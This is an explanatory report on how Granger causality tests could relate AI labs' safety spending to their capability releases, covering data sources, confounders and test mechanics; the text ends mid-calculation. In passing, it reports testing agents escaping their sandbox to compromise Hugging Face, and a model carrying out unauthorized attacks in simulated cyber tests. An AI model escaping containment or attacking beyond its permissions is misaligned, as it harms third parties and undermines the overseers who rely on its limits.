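# Granger causality tests of AI lab safety spending and capability releases: what they can and cannot show

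## What a Granger test asks, and which claims about safety investment are at stake

A Granger causality test is a statistical test of whether the past of one time series improves forecasts of another. A time series is a set of measurements of one quantity at successive dates, such as a company's headcount at the end of each quarter. The econometrician Clive Granger put the idea into testable form in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (1969). *Granger Causality* (Shojaie and Fox, 2021) traces its spread from economics and finance to genomics and neuroscience. Despite its name, the test measures forecasting power rather than causation, and one can exist without the other, as when a falling barometer helps forecast rain without causing it.

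For an AI lab, the first series would be safety effort, meaning what the lab puts into safety work, measured in staff, money, output or compute (the computing capacity used to train, test and run models). The second would be the release series, which records the lab's model releases as dates, counts per period or capability scores. Some people hold that safety work slows a lab's releases, while others hold that a lab could not release strong models without it. Either group might hope to find support in the two series.

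### Four explanations for one sequence of events

Suppose a lab's safety team grows from 40 people to 60 in the first quarter, and the lab releases its strongest model yet in the third. This sequence is ordinary, and at least four explanations fit it.

The safety work may have made the release possible, an explanation this report calls enabling. In June 2026 the AI lab Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the enabling explanation, the safeguards made that wider release possible. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes another version, in which safety work creates a false perception of safety that leads developers to deploy their models earlier. In both versions more safety effort leads to earlier releases, though they differ on whether those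 releases are safe.

Alternatively, the safety work may have delayed the release, and the model would have come out in the second quarter without the extra 20 people's tests and objections. The expected delay depends on where the safety resources come from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it gets. If the lab doubles its safety share to 10 percent by taking compute from capability research, the pace of that research at a given date and level of capability drops by about 5 percent, since √(45/50) ≈ 0.95. If the five points come from customers instead, the dates at which the lab reaches each level of capability don't change. An outsider who saw only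 the safety share would see the same increase in both cases.

In a response, cause and effect are reversed. The lab hired safety staff because of an earlier model or incident, then released its next model on a schedule that the hiring didn't affect. In December 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, advertised for a head of preparedness because, he said, models "are also starting to present some real challenges" (Fortune, 2025). A later OpenAI release would follow that hire in time without being caused by it.

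Finally, a third factor may have moved both series. A lab that raises a large sum of money can use it to hire safety researchers and train a bigger model, and the hiring is likely to show up first. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder, and it can make one series appear to drive the other. In what follows, this explanation is called the common cause.

Real episodes mix these explanations. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, described a two-week pause in one stage of training and new security work that had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," which fits a response followed by a delay. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company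 had held back parts of the development and release of Astra, its next model, while it strengthened protections. It also cited that same work as the ground for judging Astra fit for release, which fits the enabling explanation. Rapid progress in OpenAI's internal research may also be a common cause, because the company listed it among the reasons for the extra safeguards and it presumably helped to produce Astra.

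Anthropic, by contrast, argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So within one summer, OpenAI presented safety work as a reason to pause, while Anthropic presented it as the reason it could continue. The whole OpenAI episode, from the incident to the announcement that Astra was nearly ready, took place between July and September 1, so a table of quarterly figures would put all of it in a single row.

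### The definition

Let X be the series to forecast, here the lab's releases, and Y the series under test, here its safety effort. Granger begins with U, which stands for all the information in the universe up to the previous period, and compares two forecasts of X. One draws on everything in U. The other draws on everything in U except the past of Y. Both are the best forecasts that their information allows, and both leave errors. The variance of those errors, σ², measures how large they are on average after squaring. Y causes X, in Granger's sense, if

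σ²(X | U) < σ²(X | U − Y),

where the vertical bar means "using." For the lab, the condition holds if a forecaster who knew everything else about the lab and the world would still predict its releases more accurately after learning the history of its safety headcount.

Only past values of Y count. A lag is an earlier value used to predict a later one. Lag 1 is the value from one period before, and lag 2 is the value from two periods before. If growth in the safety team shows up in releases only after two quarters, the useful information is at lag 2. The test depends on the assumption that the future cannot cause the past. It does allow influence in both directions over time, which Granger calls feedback. Here, feedback would mean that safety effort helps to forecast releases and releases help to forecast safety effort. One would expect this in a lab where incidents prompt safety work and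 safety work then clears models for release.

The definition also assumes stationary series, meaning their average, spread and dependence on their own past do not change over time. Without that assumption, as Granger points out, Y might cause X at one date and not at another. A headcount that rises every year and a capability score that rises with every model are not stationary, so an analyst has to account for the trends before drawing much from the comparison.

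If the past of X predicts X exactly, nothing else can cause X under Granger's definition, because there is no error left to reduce. For example, a lab might release a model every March and September, and meet those dates only because its safety staff work through the preceding weeks. Without the staff, the releases would stop. But past releases predict future ones perfectly, so adding safety headcount can't improve the forecast, and a Granger test would find no causality. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that safety effort has no influence on releases.

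### A chosen set in place of the universe

Nobody can collect U, and Granger called its use the "one completely unreal aspect" of the definitions. He replaced it with an information set, which contains all the series whose past the forecast may use and which the researcher believes includes everything relevant. In practice, according to Hendry (2017) in *Granger Causality*, researchers drop some variables from a larger collection and use a regression and an F test to check whether their models of the remaining ones fit worse. Any result is therefore relative to the collection they started from.

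Granger saw the danger himself. If a third series drives both X and Y and the researcher leaves it out, the test may find spurious causality between X and Y. An example from his paper makes the mechanism plain once it has numbers, which here are constructed. Let A be the new money a lab raises in a quarter, measured as a deviation from its average. Safety hiring follows the money at once, and releases follow it one quarter later:

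Y(t) = A(t) + noise
X(t) = A(t−1) + noise

Money in each quarter is independent of money in every other quarter, both noise terms are independent of everything else, and all three have variance 1. Safety hiring has no effect on releases. Past releases don't help a forecaster predict the next quarter's releases, so a forecast based only on them has an error variance of 2, half from the money and half from the noise. Last quarter's safety hiring is a noisy measure of last quarter's money, so adding it to the forecast reduces the error variance to 1.5. Safety hiring therefore Granger-causes releases within the set {X, Y}. If the forecaster can also see last quarter's money, the error variance falls to 1, and safety hiring no longer improves the forecast.

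A rough estimate of the money does not solve the problem. If the forecaster has an outside estimate of A whose error has variance 1, the forecast variance is 1.5 with the estimate alone and about 1.33 with safety hiring added. Hiring still seems to matter because it carries information about the money that the estimate lacks. This is a problem for work on AI labs, where outsiders often have to estimate budgets and compute, the most obvious of the missing series.

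The hidden factor can also produce a false finding in either direction. Shojaie and Fox simulated three series in which the first drives the other two and those two never influence each other. When the first series reached the second after one period and the third after two, a test that left out the first found that the second Granger-caused the third. When they swapped the delays, the test found the reverse. If the lab's money turns into safety staff faster than into models, safety effort will seem to drive releases, but if the lab spends on training first and hires safety staff afterward, releases will seem to drive safety effort.

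Shojaie and Fox list several conditions for reading a Granger result as cause and effect, including having every relevant series, measuring without error, and sampling at an interval that matches the true delay. They judge each condition unlikely to hold in practice, and all of them even less likely to hold at once.

### Preceding, forecasting and affecting

Writers on safety investment easily confuse three claims: that safety effort comes before releases, that it helps forecast them, and that changing safety effort would change releases.

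The claim about order is the weakest. In a lab that hires steadily and releases a model every few months, some safety hiring comes before every release and some comes after. Knowing only that a safety team grew two quarters before a strong model came out doesn't rule out any of the four explanations.

A Granger test addresses the claim about forecasting, and its result depends on which data the forecast already uses. If safety hiring merely responded to earlier models and incidents, adding hiring figures won't improve a forecast that already uses the record of those models and incidents. Nor will it help if hiring and the outcome being forecast share a common cause that the forecast already includes and measures well. So if hiring figures still improve the forecast after these series are included, that is evidence against mere response and against the common causes included. An omitted common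 cause could still explain the improvement.

Even when data on past safety work clearly improve forecasts of releases, a Granger test does not show whether that work enables releases or delays them. *Open Source Software Sustainability* (2022), which applies the test to software projects, notes that it does not identify the sign of the relation. An analyst can inspect the signs of the individual lags, but a delay makes them hard to interpret. If extra safety work pushes a release from the second quarter to the third, releases fall at one lag and rise at the next, and an analyst who looked only at the later lag would conclude that safety work produces releases.

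Policy depends on the claim about what would happen if somebody intervened to change a lab's safety effort. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, which has published proposals for pacing AI development, wants minimum compute shares for safety research. A regulator weighing such a rule needs to know whether a lab forced to spend more on safety would release its models earlier, later or on the same dates. Releases would come earlier if safety work enables them and later if it delays them. The dates would not change if safety spending only responds to releases or if a common cause drives both.

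| Explanation | Does safety effort come before the release? | Does its past improve the forecast? | Would adding safety effort change releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling | Yes | Usually | Yes, more or earlier releases |
| Delay | Yes | Usually | Yes, later releases |
| Response | Yes, before the next release | Only if the forecast leaves out earlier releases and incidents | No |
| Common cause | If the outside factor reaches safety work first | Only if the forecast leaves out that factor or measures it badly | No |

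One series can help forecast another without affecting it. Shojaie and Fox recall a 1982 commentary by Sheehan and Grieves, who used the method to show that US gross national product causes sunspots. A rebuttal the following year suggested that a different model would have led to a different conclusion. Readers can tell that the sunspot result is wrong, but they couldn't rely on common sense to catch a false finding that safety hiring causes releases or holds them back, because either would sound plausible.

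### Published tests

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a Granger test of an AI lab's safety effort against its releases. Gan comes closest to the question with a theory of how safety compute could shift when capabilities arrive, but takes the numbers from a scenario and tests no historical series. The closest use of the method is *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), which applies it to the shares of AI publications held by China, the United States, the European Union and India, and notes that the test detects temporal precedence, not causation. *AI Incident Forecasting*, a prize-winning hackathon project, extrapolates the counts in a public database of AI incidents and predicts a six- to elevenfold rise within five years, but uses no data on what labs spend on safety.

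*Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) studies a related question, the timing between people's exposure to AI innovation and the public response to it. One of its checks is relevant to any attempt to infer the effects of releases from monthly data. To test whether the relationship changed in each month of 2022, the study compared a single model of the surrounding two years with separate models for the year before and the year after. Four of the months contained milestones, including the launch of ChatGPT, and the other eight served as placebos. The strongest apparent break was in February, a placebo month, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked eleventh of twelve. However, another measure, the size of the shift in the relationship, peaked around that launch.

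## Building the data: safety effort, incidents, releases and compute

A Granger test of one lab needs a safety series and a release series with values for the same dates. It also needs series for the most likely confounders, especially compute. Release dates are public and exact to the day. For almost everything else, analysts have to use estimates, occasional disclosures or indirect signs such as job advertisements.

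The apparent timing of safety effort depends on which indirect measure an analyst uses. Suppose a lab advertises for safety researchers in October, they start work in January, the lab releases a model in April, and the researchers publish their results in July. Safety effort appears to come six months before the release if measured by job advertisements, three months before if measured by staff numbers, and three months after if measured by publications. Since a Granger test relies on the order of events, the choice of measure can determine which series appears to predict the other.

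### The safety share of compute

The most direct public measurement of safety effort is from a single week at one lab. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 17, 2026) covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well its staff oversee AI agents, and where its compute goes. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, reports that safety research took 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute from July 13 to July 20, 2026. Within the work led by Anthropic's model Claude, safety research took 12 percent of the compute.

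The 6 percent figure is a safety compute share, the fraction of a lab's research and development compute that goes to safety work. It is a single observation, and a Granger test needs a series that varies. Taking 6 percent of Anthropic's total compute in every earlier quarter would produce a series exactly proportional to total compute, so it would add nothing to a forecast that already used total compute.

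A lab's safety share can also change while its safety work stays the same. If a lab devotes 6 of its 100 units of compute to safety and then adds a training run that uses another 50, the safety share falls to 4 percent, although the safety researchers have as much compute as before. A useful disclosure would therefore give amounts as well as shares.

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process." But according to PyTorchKR, to verify the 6 percent, Anthropic would have to publish its category definitions alongside the figures, and someone would have to rerun its classifier, the program that sorts computing jobs into categories, on a random sample. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organizations and give them about as much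 access as its own risk teams have.

Even when a lab shares data with evaluators, everyone else may still be unable to see it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A lab could give the same reason for withholding a monthly record of how it divides its compute.

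### What counts as safety work

The 6 percent depends on which projects Anthropic counted as safety research, and many projects are hard to classify. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer in some respects but also a better product. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to separate the two kinds of work for a policy that would limit the compute labs spend on improving capabilities. They consider a perfect classification infeasible and would rather label harmless work as capabilities work than let capabilities work escape the limit.

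That preference makes sense for a limit, but it distorts a safety series because it excludes safety research that also improves capabilities. Westover and Sheffield exempt narrow product development as well as narrow safety work, so what remains after subtracting capabilities work is only partly safety work.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a lab that uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and development and 4 percent for other research and development. Another 4 percent runs safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse of the lab's models, and the rest serves customers or sits idle. Three reasonable definitions of safety compute give three different shares for this lab.

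| What counts as safety work | Calculation | Safety compute share |
|---|---|---|
| All research and development outside capabilities | 4 / (64 + 4) | 5.9% |
| The same, plus safeguard classifiers | (4 + 4) / (64 + 4 + 4) | 11.1% |
| Half of the non-capabilities research, assuming the other half is product work | 2 / (64 + 4) | 2.9% |

Comparisons between labs are risky for this reason, but a test on a single lab can still be valid with a poor definition. If the definition captures the same fraction of the lab's safety work in every period, the series is too low by a constant factor, which rescales the regression coefficient but doesn't change the test result. Changing the definition partway through is a bigger problem. If the lab in the example began to count its classifiers in March, its safety share would nearly double that month without any new safety work.

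### Audited disclosures every two weeks

Dean and Larsen want labs to move compute away from capabilities research in a way that outsiders can confirm. Under their proposal, each lab would log every computing job, including its processor hours, the person or program that started it, and the code and data it used. Labs own many kinds of chip, so they would convert the hours into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into categories.

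The lab would publish the resulting allocation, perhaps every two weeks, together with its methods, an estimated error rate and descriptions of a random sample of, say, 30 projects outside capabilities research. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure.

Such a record would suit a Granger test much better than anything public today. Each lab would report 26 observations a year using the same definition, so a lab that began in January 2027 would have 52 by the end of 2028. The analyst would still need an estimate of the lab's total compute to convert the percentages into amounts of compute.

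The proposal may not be accurate enough to track safety compute. Dean and Larsen judge their basic procedure too easy to game, and estimate that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means six percentage points of a lab's total compute, the error could exceed the 4 percent that the example lab devotes to research outside capabilities. An error of that size could be small enough to verify a slowdown in capabilities research, which takes most of the compute, but still large enough to hide changes in a safety series.

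The proposal, dated November 17, 2026, highlights two forms of evasion in particular that don't require outright lying: using computers outside the company and labeling capabilities work as something else. It would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that large developers publish under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and later move them to a channel where false statements carry real liability, such as financial filings. No lab appears to publish a series of these disclosures yet.

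### Staff and job postings

No lab appears to publish a running count of its safety staff, although headcount looks simpler to measure than compute. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in March 2026 that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That conveys the scale, but a Granger test depends on changes from one period to the next. An error of 20 people would hardly affect Olson's argument, but it would be as large as the whole increase at a lab whose safety team grew from 40 to 60.

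Headcount also becomes a worse measure of effort as AI takes over more of the work. In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development tasks, according to PyTorchKR. *Leading AI companies*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, includes an estimate that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month.

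Safety teams may have shifted more of their work to AI than other teams have. At Anthropic, safety took 12 percent of the compute in AI-led work but 6 percent of research compute overall, so the AI-led share of safety compute was twice the AI-led share of all research compute. A safety team whose size stays flat through 2026 may therefore be doing far more work at the end of the year than at the beginning.

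Job postings are the only measure of safety effort that is both frequent and public. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, last updated on November 25, 2026. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) compares open roles in early March 2026 with those a year earlier, so usable figures go back at least to early 2025.

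Job postings, however, show the roles a company wants to fill, not the people it employs. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. A single listing for a research engineer might produce one hire, ten hires or none. A fall in open safety roles is especially hard to interpret, because the lab may have filled them or canceled them. An analyst with a daily archive can avoid part of this problem by counting new listings each month instead of open ones.

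Shares of job postings mislead in the same way as shares of compute. Over the year to March 2026, sales and related work rose from 17 to 31 percent of open roles at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. All research, including safety, made up only 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI by the end of that period. If a lab hired safety researchers at a steady rate while its sales force expanded, safety's share of its postings would fall.

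The analyst also has to decide which job listings are for safety work. A title such as "Research Engineer" doesn't show this, so the analyst must read the descriptions and apply the same rule to all of them, including the old ones.

### Published research and safety grades

Publication records go further back. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind (from 2023). Finke had Google's Gemini 3 Flash model assign probabilities to safety, capabilities and other topics based on each title, then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no. Curves fitted to each company's results showed the safety share rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic.

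The decline at Anthropic may have little to do with safety effort. Finke suggests that the company's capabilities staff may have begun to publicize more of their work. One reader of the post noticed that the collection seemed to leave out a separate Anthropic blog on alignment research, where much of the company's safety work appears. Another argued that labs publish little of the research that improves their leading models, so one can't tell from publications what fraction of the work on those models concerns safety. DeepMind publishes a good deal of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its measured safety share.

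The quarterly post counts are also small. Anthropic's 86 posts average about four a quarter, and OpenAI's 59 average between one and two. With four posts in a quarter, reclassifying one changes the safety share by 25 percentage points. Finke's smooth curve hides this scatter, but it is unsuitable for a Granger test because it draws on all the posts at once. Its value for 2023 depends partly on posts from 2024 and 2025, and a Granger test allows forecasts based only on past data.

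The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the safety practices of nine companies twice a year. For the fourth edition, in July 2026, seven reviewers assessed the companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, which helps with comparisons over time. But four editions give at most four observations per company, and the grades have changed little. Anthropic, for example, received a C+ in both of the last two editions.

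The grades also depend partly on releases, because one of the six domains covers companies' risk assessments of their current flagship models. If a lab releases a new flagship with thorough tests, the release itself may raise the lab's grade. An analyst who used the grades to study releases would therefore have a safety series that partly reflects the releases.

### Evaluation budgets

No AI lab appears to disclose what it spends on evaluations, the tests that check models for dangerous abilities or behavior. Public breakdowns of spending cover only broad categories. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on computing for research and development, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. The figures come from press reports of the company's projections, and Epoch AI calls its estimates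 for Anthropic "somewhat speculative."

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, released much fuller financial accounts when they went public in January 2026, but Epoch AI's breakdown of their spending has no line for safety or evaluation either. The cost of the processors that run the tests probably falls under computing, the testers' salaries under staff, and payments to outside evaluators under other spending.

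Two-week disclosures like those Dean and Larsen propose would not fully solve this, because their scheme counts evaluations as internal use of models, along with coding agents and some training compute. It would need a separate line for evaluations.

An analyst could instead count the tests a lab describes when it releases a model. But this count changes only on release days, so it can't show whether testing increased before a release or how long the testing took.

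### Incident counts

Incidents are some of what safety work tries to prevent, not a measure of safety effort. They may also prompt safety work, as OpenAI's security work after the Hugging Face attack showed. They belong in the test's information set, where they help separate a response from other explanations.

The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced public collection of media reports about AI mishaps. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 148 incidents from May through July 2026, bringing the numbering to 1618. Atherton's earlier roundup reports 108 additions from November 2025 through January 2026, and the numbering implies 109 from February through April. The latest count is more than a third higher than either earlier count, but this does not by itself show that AI became more dangerous.

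Atherton warns against that reading. Editors add incidents after they happen, sometimes years later, and the summer batch includes cases from 2020 and 2021. About 15 of the 148 concern AI-generated media in Kosovo, because reports about an election there prompted Atherton to search for earlier cases. Several events involving AI agents happened or drew more coverage near the end of July but missed the cutoff, so they belong to the next batch.

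Sorting the incidents by event date corrects part of this but introduces another error. Reports about recent months are still coming in, so the latest part of the series will always look too low. Counts for past years also continue to change, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, a series based on the database. An analyst should therefore save a dated copy of the data before running any tests. The Our World in Data series now has only 14 yearly values, from 2012 to 2025.

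Few of the incidents concern the safety of a leading lab's models. Atherton places 27 of the 148 under scams and impersonation and 18 under robots and vehicles, including robotaxis that drove into flooded roads and closed construction zones. Only 11 fall under AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. An analyst studying one lab would have to select the cases that involve its models, leaving a handful per quarter.

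The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), collects far more cases. It listed about 17,991 incidents and hazards as of late September 2026. Its software scans news reports and labels an event a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. The hazards listed for September 29 included a warning to investors in Anthropic's stock prospectus and a forecast that 11 million American workers would have to change occupations by 2035. The monitor also listed a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack under that date, two months after the attack.

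Another entry from the same day shows how safety work can raise the count. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in 29.2 percent of simulated cybersecurity tests. The monitor's software classified that result as a hazard. If testers examine more models more closely, the number of recorded hazards will increase even if the models stay the same, and safety effort will seem to help predict hazards.

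More users and more reporting have a similar effect. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

recorded incidents = users × incidents per user × fraction reported.

Suppose a lab has 100 million users and one serious incident per million users, and journalists report a tenth of the incidents. The recorded count is 10. A year later, the lab has 200 million users and journalists report 15 percent of incidents, so the count rises to 30 although the risk per user is unchanged. Even if that risk had fallen by a third, the count would have doubled to 20.

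Actual incident counts have risen in this way. Globaia, a site that collects AI failures, cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, links the clearer evidence of harm to the widespread adoption of AI. According to the OECD, incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, but product launches and stock offerings also add to that news, so the share can fall even when the number of incidents does not.

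For a single lab, a short list of serious incidents with exact dates is probably more useful than any of these totals. An analyst can compile the list from the lab's own reports and the press, and set the threshold for "serious" before looking at the releases.

### Release dates, counts and scores

Release dates are the most reliable data available. Labs announce them, journalists report them, and the record goes back to each lab's first model. But neither a list of dates nor a count of releases per quarter shows whether a release was a small update or a major advance.

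Google's releases in late 2026 show that the number of releases can be a poor measure of capability. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A lab that put the same advances into one larger model at the end of that period would have counted one release. If Google had also expanded its safety team that summer, a test on release counts could link the extra releases to the new staff, even though they came from a change in how the company packages its models.

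Capability scores address this by measuring how good each model is, but tests have a ceiling. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

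The next model can gain at most 2.4 points on FrontierMath, however capable it is, so a series of scores would rise steeply for 14 months and then go flat. If a lab doubled its safety staff in the summer of 2026, a Granger test might show that safety hiring predicts an end to progress, even though the scores went flat because they were near the benchmark's maximum.

The log-odds transformation, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the fraction correct, spreads out the scores near the ceiling. It turns 5 percent into −2.9, 50 percent into 0 and 97.6 percent into 3.7. On this scale the step from 90 to 97.6 percent is as large as the step from 50 to about 82. The transformation helps in the upper middle of the range, but close to the top, one more correct answer changes the result a great deal, and a perfect score becomes infinite. It also can't correct for changes in the test itself, and GPT-6 Astra's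 score comes from a revised version of Tier 4.

Indexes that combine several tests stay useful longer because their makers can add harder tests as models approach the maximum score on the old ones. Epoch AI reports that on its cybersecurity index, the Cyber ECI, the best open-weight model (Z.ai's GLM-5.3) scored where the leading closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier. Measuring capability in months behind the leader avoids a ceiling as long as the leader keeps improving. But a competitor's release can then change a lab's value on a day when the lab released nothing.

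For most purposes, the best release series combines dates with scores. The analyst records the lab's highest score to date on one broad index and counts a release only if it raises that score by some minimum amount, which excludes minor variants. The minimum is arbitrary, so the analyst should set it in advance.

### Limited preview and general release

A release can also have more than one date, because a lab may give a model to selected users before opening it to everyone. Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected users before it released the safer version, Fable 5, to the public. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the company within days to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds. An analyst could date this episode to either launch, and could count the suspended model as released or not.

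Capability scores also depend on whether the series counts models that aren't generally available. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index on October 28, 2026, when only selected users had access, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A series of top scores would include it from that day, but a series of generally available models would leave it out.

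Which release date to use depends on the claim being tested. The general release date suits the claim that safety work delays public access to new models. For the claim that safety work slows capability development, the date when someone outside the lab first used the model is a better fit, though it still misses any earlier period when only the lab's staff used it.

Under the enabling explanation, stronger safeguards should shorten the interval between preview and general release, but if safety work mainly adds tests and objections, the interval should grow. A lab could also respond to extra safety work by starting its previews earlier without moving general release, and a series with only one date per model would not show this.

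### Compute as a control series

Compute belongs in the information set because it affects both series, and Epoch AI publishes the most useful public estimates of it. Epoch AI's database of AI companies, updated on November 23, 2026, covers revenue, funding, staff and compute. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

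Fourfold yearly growth is about 41 percent per quarter. An analyst with only a few firm figures for compute could fill in the missing quarters at that steady rate, but the result would be a smooth curve. It could account for the general trend in compute, but it would not show when the lab opened a data center or ran short of chips, which are the events most likely to move safety work and releases together.

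Spending also differs from computing capacity, because prices change and newer chips can do more computation. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs (a family of AI chips) that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 percent while their total computing capacity doubled, so counting chips would have missed a good part of the growth.

Epoch AI's estimates for five leading labs avoid that error by converting all compute to H100 equivalents, but they have other ambiguities, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own cloud services, and it is debatable whether that capacity should count as the labs' compute. An unknown share of DeepMind's compute serves Google's other business. None of these estimates isolates the compute a lab uses for research and development, which matters most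 for a new model.

World compute totals are easier to find than figures for individual labs, but they are a poor substitute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share the year before. A lab whose share is growing can expand its compute in a quarter when world supply hardly changes.

### The series compared

The most practical combination available in December 2026 is a monthly count of new safety postings, a release series with dates and scores, a dated list of serious incidents and an estimate of compute. For Anthropic and OpenAI, this dataset could start in early 2025, which gives fewer than 24 monthly observations per lab. The ratings below assume a test on a single lab.

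| Series | Frequency | Length by December 2026 | Fitness for a Granger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety compute share, Anthropic | Once | One week in July 2026 | Unusable until repeated |
| Audited compute allocation, Dean and Larsen | Every two weeks, if adopted | None | Potentially the best, if the error is small enough |
| Safety headcount, Olson | Once | March 2026 | Unusable |
| Job postings, Epoch AI | Daily | From early 2025 or before | Fair: shows hiring plans and needs sorting by hand |
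| Share of publications on safety, Finke | Irregular | From 2016, 2021 or 2023 to 2025, depending on the lab | Poor: few items, and publication habits change |
| Safety grades, Future of Life Institute | Twice a year | Four editions | Poor: too few values, and partly dependent on releases |
| Evaluation budget | None found | None | Unusable |
| AI Incident Database | Continuous, with roundups every three months | Yearly totals from 2012 | Poor as a total, fair as a source for a list of one lab's incidents |
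| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, OECD | Continuous | About 17,991 entries by late September 2026 | Poor: follows news coverage |
| Release dates | Exact to the day | From each lab's first model | Good for timing, silent on capability |
| Release counts | Any interval | From each lab's first model | Poor: depends on how a lab packages its models |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 scores | With each tested model | July 2025 to September 2026 | Poor: now at the ceiling |
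| Best score to date on a broad index | With each tested model | Depends on the index | Good, if the index keeps adding harder tests |
| Compute spending, Epoch AI | Yearly at first, quarterly for recent periods | From 2023 for Anthropic | Fair as a control, weak on short-term changes |

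## Running the test step by step

A basic Granger test needs two series, one for safety effort (s) and one for releases (r). In this section's constructed example, s is the quarterly change in a lab's safety staff, in tens of people, and r is the quarterly gain in the lab's best score on a capability index, in points. Both series use changes rather than levels because the test assumes stationary series.

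### The restricted and full models

The analyst fits two forecasting equations to the same quarters. The restricted model predicts releases from their own past. With two lags, it is

r(t) = a₀ + a₁r(t−1) + a₂r(t−2) + e(t).

The full model adds the past of safety effort:

r(t) = a₀ + a₁r(t−1) + a₂r(t−2) + b₁s(t−1) + b₂s(t−2) + u(t).

Here a₀ is a constant, the other a's and the b's are coefficients, and e and u are the errors. The analyst estimates each equation by least squares, choosing the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The full model is one equation of a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each of several series from the lags of all of them.

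Safety hiring in the current quarter, s(t), appears in neither equation, because the test uses only past values as predictors. If safety work delays a release by two weeks, and both the work and the delay fall within one quarter, a quarterly test will probably miss the effect.

The null hypothesis is that every coefficient on safety effort is zero, here b₁ = b₂ = 0. To test it, the analyst compares how well the two models fit:

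F = [(RSS restricted − RSS full) / q] / [RSS full / (T − k)].

RSS is the residual sum of squares, the total of a model's squared errors. The null hypothesis sets q coefficients to zero, and here q is 2. T is the number of usable rows of data, and k is the number of coefficients in the full model, including the constant. T − k is the degrees of freedom.

The numerator of F is the reduction in squared error per added coefficient, and the denominator is the error variance that remains in the full model. If past safety effort doesn't help forecast releases, the two should be similar, so F should be around 1. A much larger F is evidence against the null hypothesis.

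### A worked example

Suppose the analyst has 16 quarters of data. Sixteen headcounts give 15 changes, and the first two changes can serve only as lags, so 13 rows remain. The full model has five coefficients (a₀, a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂), which leaves 8 degrees of freedom.

Let the restricted model's residual sum of squares be 1.00 and the full model's 0.60. Then

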